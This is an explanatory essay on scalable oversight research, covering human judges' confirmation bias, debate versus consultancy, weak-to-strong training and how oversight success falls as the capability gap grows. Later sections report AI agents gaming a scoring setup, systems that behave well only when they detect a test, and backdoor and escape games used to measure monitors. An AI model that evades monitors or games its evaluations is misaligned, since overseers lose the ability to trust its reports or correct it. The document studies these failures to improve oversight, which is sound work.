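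The longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), shows that reading arguments for both sides made participants move less towards the model's answer and made them more accurate when the model was wrong. In 72 conversations across both groups, participants reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they drew out contradictions or worked out the answer by asking in several ways. In another 20, the model switched to the correct answer during the chat, so the participant had little to detect.

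The second experiment gave people more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For every question, they stated an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. The researchers had told them that GPT-4's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of the freelancers also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to investigate.

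The group with suggestions got 73% right and the group without got 74%. Someone who accepted every answer from GPT-4 would have got 75%.

After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Many wrote that they had found nothing to contradict it. Such a search does provide some evidence, but often very little. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and 20 minutes of research would expose 10% of wrong answers and never cast doubt on a right one. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the answer is right rises to

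0.75/(0.75 + 0.25 × 0.9) = 77%.

This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. The suggestions did not counteract it, partly because many were poor. On the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the correct answer.

These results concern lay people, two simple methods and specialist questions with two options. Expert judges might search more effectively. But the participants knew that the model was usually right and saw its answer before looking for evidence, as most overseers of a capable system will. Their difficulty did not come from the model being particularly persuasive or deceptive.

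### Debate and what to compare it with

Debate addresses part of this problem by giving the judge a case for each side. Two copies of a strong model defend opposite answers over several rounds, and a weaker judge picks the winner. In many experiments the debaters can read a text that the judge can't, which imitates the knowledge gap between an AI system and its overseer. The method works if a true claim is easier to defend than a false one.

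Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one model, assigned to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Recchia and colleagues cite experiments by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) in which debate beat this kind of consultancy. Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate with stronger debaters but less accurate with stronger consultants, because judges agreed with stronger consultants more often whichever answer they argued for. The trend for debate is more encouraging for overseeing increasingly capable systems than a high score at one level of ability.

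The size of debate's advantage over consultancy depends on how the consultant's side is chosen. If the consultant is assigned the correct answer half the time, a judge that always agrees with it is right 50% of the time. In open consultancy, which Kenton and colleagues tested in 2024 with weaker models as judges, the consultant chooses its own side. If it chooses correctly 75% of the time, a judge that always agrees with it is also right 75% of the time. A debate judge with 70% accuracy would therefore do better than a judge that always agrees with an assigned consultant, but worse than one that always agrees with this open consultant.

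The assigned consultancy baseline shows how judges cope with a model that argues for falsehoods half the time, while open consultancy shows whether a method improves on trusting a model that is usually right. Kenton and colleagues found open consultancy hard to beat reliably. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges had done better with a scalable oversight method than with open consultancy from a leading model.

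### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Most of these experiments count only whether the judge reached the right verdict. A judge can reject a wrong answer for a reason unrelated to its error, and such a verdict provides little evidence about how the judge will do on harder questions.

Suppose an overseer rejects 90 of 100 flawed solutions, 60 because it found the actual error and 30 because they were clumsily written. If a more capable system makes the same errors in polished prose, the overseer will catch only 60. No one could predict this drop from the original 90% alone, just as no one could tell from a good score on a random split that the forest model was relying on location.

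*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) measures verdicts and reasons separately. It contains long solutions, some correct and some flawed, to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other subjects. Experts have described the errors in most of the flawed solutions. In one test, AI models read arguments about whether a computer program was correct. The best model's verdicts scored 0.97 on a measure where 1 is perfect, but it named the real problem in 77% of the flawed arguments.

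A harder test used arguments that reached the right conclusion about the program but misdescribed what was wrong with it. The best model found the flaw in 40% of these, and human experts in 26%. These scores are low partly because experts disagreed about what the main error was, and they also depend on another AI model's decisions about whether two descriptions of the error matched. Even so, judges who already know the conclusion is right seem to examine the reasoning less closely or have more trouble seeing its flaws.

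On graduate science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at locating the errors. Someone choosing between them to check answers to harder questions would learn more from how well each locates errors.

### Weak models as teachers

Experiments with people are slow and cover only a small range of ability. In 2023 a team at OpenAI replaced the human overseer with a small model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new questions and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They then compared the larger model with a copy trained on correct answers. Later papers, such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), kept the design and its main measure, the performance gap recovered:

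PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak)/(strong ceiling − weak).

If the small teacher gets 60% right, its student 70% and the student trained on correct answers 80%, the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher.

Students almost always beat their teachers, but how much depended on the task. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often had a performance gap recovered (PGR) above 0.5. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers, and it fell as the student grew. On predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, PGR was usually about 0.1. This task is the closest to oversight, because developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

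Burns and colleagues improved some of these results by rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the teacher's. On the language questions, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 when the gap between teacher and student was widest. On chess, results improved when each model taught a slightly larger one. Neither technique worked on every task.

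The students also learned some of their teachers' mistakes. When the gap between teacher and student was wide, the student's accuracy rose and then fell during training. Stopping at the peak would have added about 15 percentage points to the PGR on language questions, but finding the peak requires the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical analysis, also concludes that the main limits are the quality of the teacher and too much training on its labels.

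Burns and colleagues give two reasons their test may be too easy. The large model had been trained on text by people who could do these tasks well, so the small teacher only had to bring out an ability that the text had demonstrated. No such text exists for abilities beyond the human level. A small model's mistakes may also have been hard for the large model to imitate. Human mistakes would be easier to imitate, because language models are trained on so much human writing.

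Results from April 2026 show how much a PGR can depend on its setting. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents search for better ways to train a student model with 4 billion parameters using a teacher with 0.5 billion. Two researchers had spent a week tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat data. The agents reached 0.97 after five days.

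Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method then scored 0.94 on maths but 0.47 on coding. Their second-best scored 0.75 on maths and made the coding results worse. The team also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's own training system, and found no statistically significant improvement. They suspect that better ways of eliciting the model's preferences would help. Still, the 0.97 alone would have led people to expect much better results than the method achieved elsewhere.

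### Oversight as the gap widens

A species modeller can hold out larger and larger blocks of data to see how quickly a model's accuracy falls. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) did something similar for overseers in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, pairing AI models of many ability levels in four games.

They measured ability with Elo scores, which come from chess. If an overseer has a score of G in a game and its opponent has H, the overseer's chance of winning is

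1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal scores give a 50% chance of winning, and a deficit of 400 points gives a chance of 1/11, or about 9%. For general ability, the team used scores from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. They then fitted curves showing how skill in each game rises with general ability, and used them to estimate an overseer's chance of success against a system 400 points above it in general ability.

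| Game | The overseer has to | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | pick the true side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | find the one hidden killer among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses at random succeeds in half of all debates, so debate's 51.7% success rate represents almost no oversight, even though it seems far better than the rest.

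The estimates already assume the best use of nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. Suppose overseers have a 400-point advantage in a game over systems of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game for both overseers and systems. Against a system 400 points more capable, the overseer has no advantage left and wins 50% of the time. With an intermediate model halfway, each of the two checks has a 200-point advantage and succeeds 76% of the time, so both succeed 0.76 × 0.76 = 58% of the time. With four smaller steps, each check succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time. Adding steps helps until the greater chance that one of them fails outweighs the benefit of a smaller gap at each step.

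The slopes of the curves differ between games, which matters for overseeing stronger systems. In debates about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. In the programming game, the attacker's skill rose faster than the overseer's, mainly because stronger models more often produced a hidden fault that worked. Their working faults were no harder to detect than those from weaker models.

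Engels and colleagues told the models to play these roles and did not train any of them to deceive. The games are also much simpler than real oversight. For their estimates, the researchers assumed that the fitted lines continue and that each check in a chain is independent of the others. The percentages could therefore be far off in practice, but the study reports how success changes with the gap, which most oversight experiments leave out.

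### Systems that respond to the test

An AI system can change in response to its overseer. The comparison with ecology fails here because a modeller's choice of cross-validation doesn't affect where trees grow.

Developers often train a system to produce answers that a judge accepts. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the system gets half of all questions right. For every 100 questions, the judge accepts on average 47.5 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so about 90% of the accepted answers are right. Training then teaches the system to give whichever answer the judge is most likely to accept. Suppose the system could give 20 different wrong answers to each question it can't solve, each with an independent 10% chance of acceptance. The judge would accept at least one of them for about 88% of those questions (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the system learns to give those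 answers, the judge accepts about 44 wrong answers per 100 questions, and only about 52% of the accepted answers are right.

The judge in this example is as good as before and would still get the same score on the original test. That test measured its errors on ordinary wrong answers, but training on the judge's own verdicts has since selected the wrong answers it misses.

Wen and colleagues removed the correct answers from the workspace of the agents that searched for training methods, and returned only a score for each submission. On the maths and coding tasks, some agents found ways to score well without using the weak teacher, which defeated the purpose of the exercise. The team detected and disqualified these entries. Limiting submissions stopped the problem only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten across hundreds of hours of work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks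 from Automated AI Research* lists other reports of AI systems that faked tests, left work incomplete or circumvented controls.

A system may also behave differently because it detects a test. Santos-Grueiro's proof about systems that detect evaluations applies to tests of overseers too. Suppose a system would break its instructions in 10% of real cases, but detects nine tests in ten and follows its instructions in all of those. Testers will see it break its instructions in 1% of tests. Running more tests of the same kind will make the 1% estimate more precise, but won't bring it closer to 10%.

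Checking a random sample of the system's real outputs after the fact avoids part of this problem, because the system cannot tell which ones people will check. But it doesn't help with actions that would do irreversible harm before anyone checked them.

Developers can also test the overseer directly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* describes a proposal by Chan and colleagues for oversight red-teaming, in which a company instructs an AI system to sabotage the company's research and checks whether its production oversight detects the sabotage. This resembles planting errors to see how many a critic finds. The catch rate applies only to saboteurs about as capable as the system tested, and a system following instructions may behave differently from one with its own reasons for sabotage.

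### What a transferable result would report

An oversight method's accuracy of 75% means little without details of the test, just as a map's R² of 0.5 does unless we know how its makers split the data. One such detail is the gap in capability between the overseer and the system. Bowman et al. and Recchia et al. each tested one gap per task. A result from a single gap can't show whether the method still improves on the overseer's own judgement or has already begun to fail.

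The second is the distance between the test and the intended use, including differences in subject, answer format and task length. The people in these experiments had between five minutes and about half an hour for a question with two or four options. An overseer of AI research may have to judge a month of work with no options listed, and may have far less time for each item. In their paper on comprehension audits, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers long before its content exceeds what experts can understand. A judge tested on ordinary answers is also far from its intended use if developers will train a system against its verdicts.

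The third is how error changes as the gap and the distance grow. Overall accuracy can hide the error that matters most, the share of wrong answers that the overseer accepts. Suppose researchers give an overseer 100 flawed answers at each of four gaps and get these results:

| Gap in Elo points | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers accepted | 5% | 8% | 13% | 21% |

The developer wants to use the overseer at a gap of 600. A straight line through the results predicts that the overseer will accept 30% of flawed answers there, while a curve that grows by the same factor at each step predicts 55%. With only 100 answers per gap, chance could explain why the results differ from either one, so the data can't show which is right. A test at a gap of 500, where the two predict 25% and 34%, could help decide between them if it included several hundred flawed answers and experts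 could still tell which answers at that gap were flawed.
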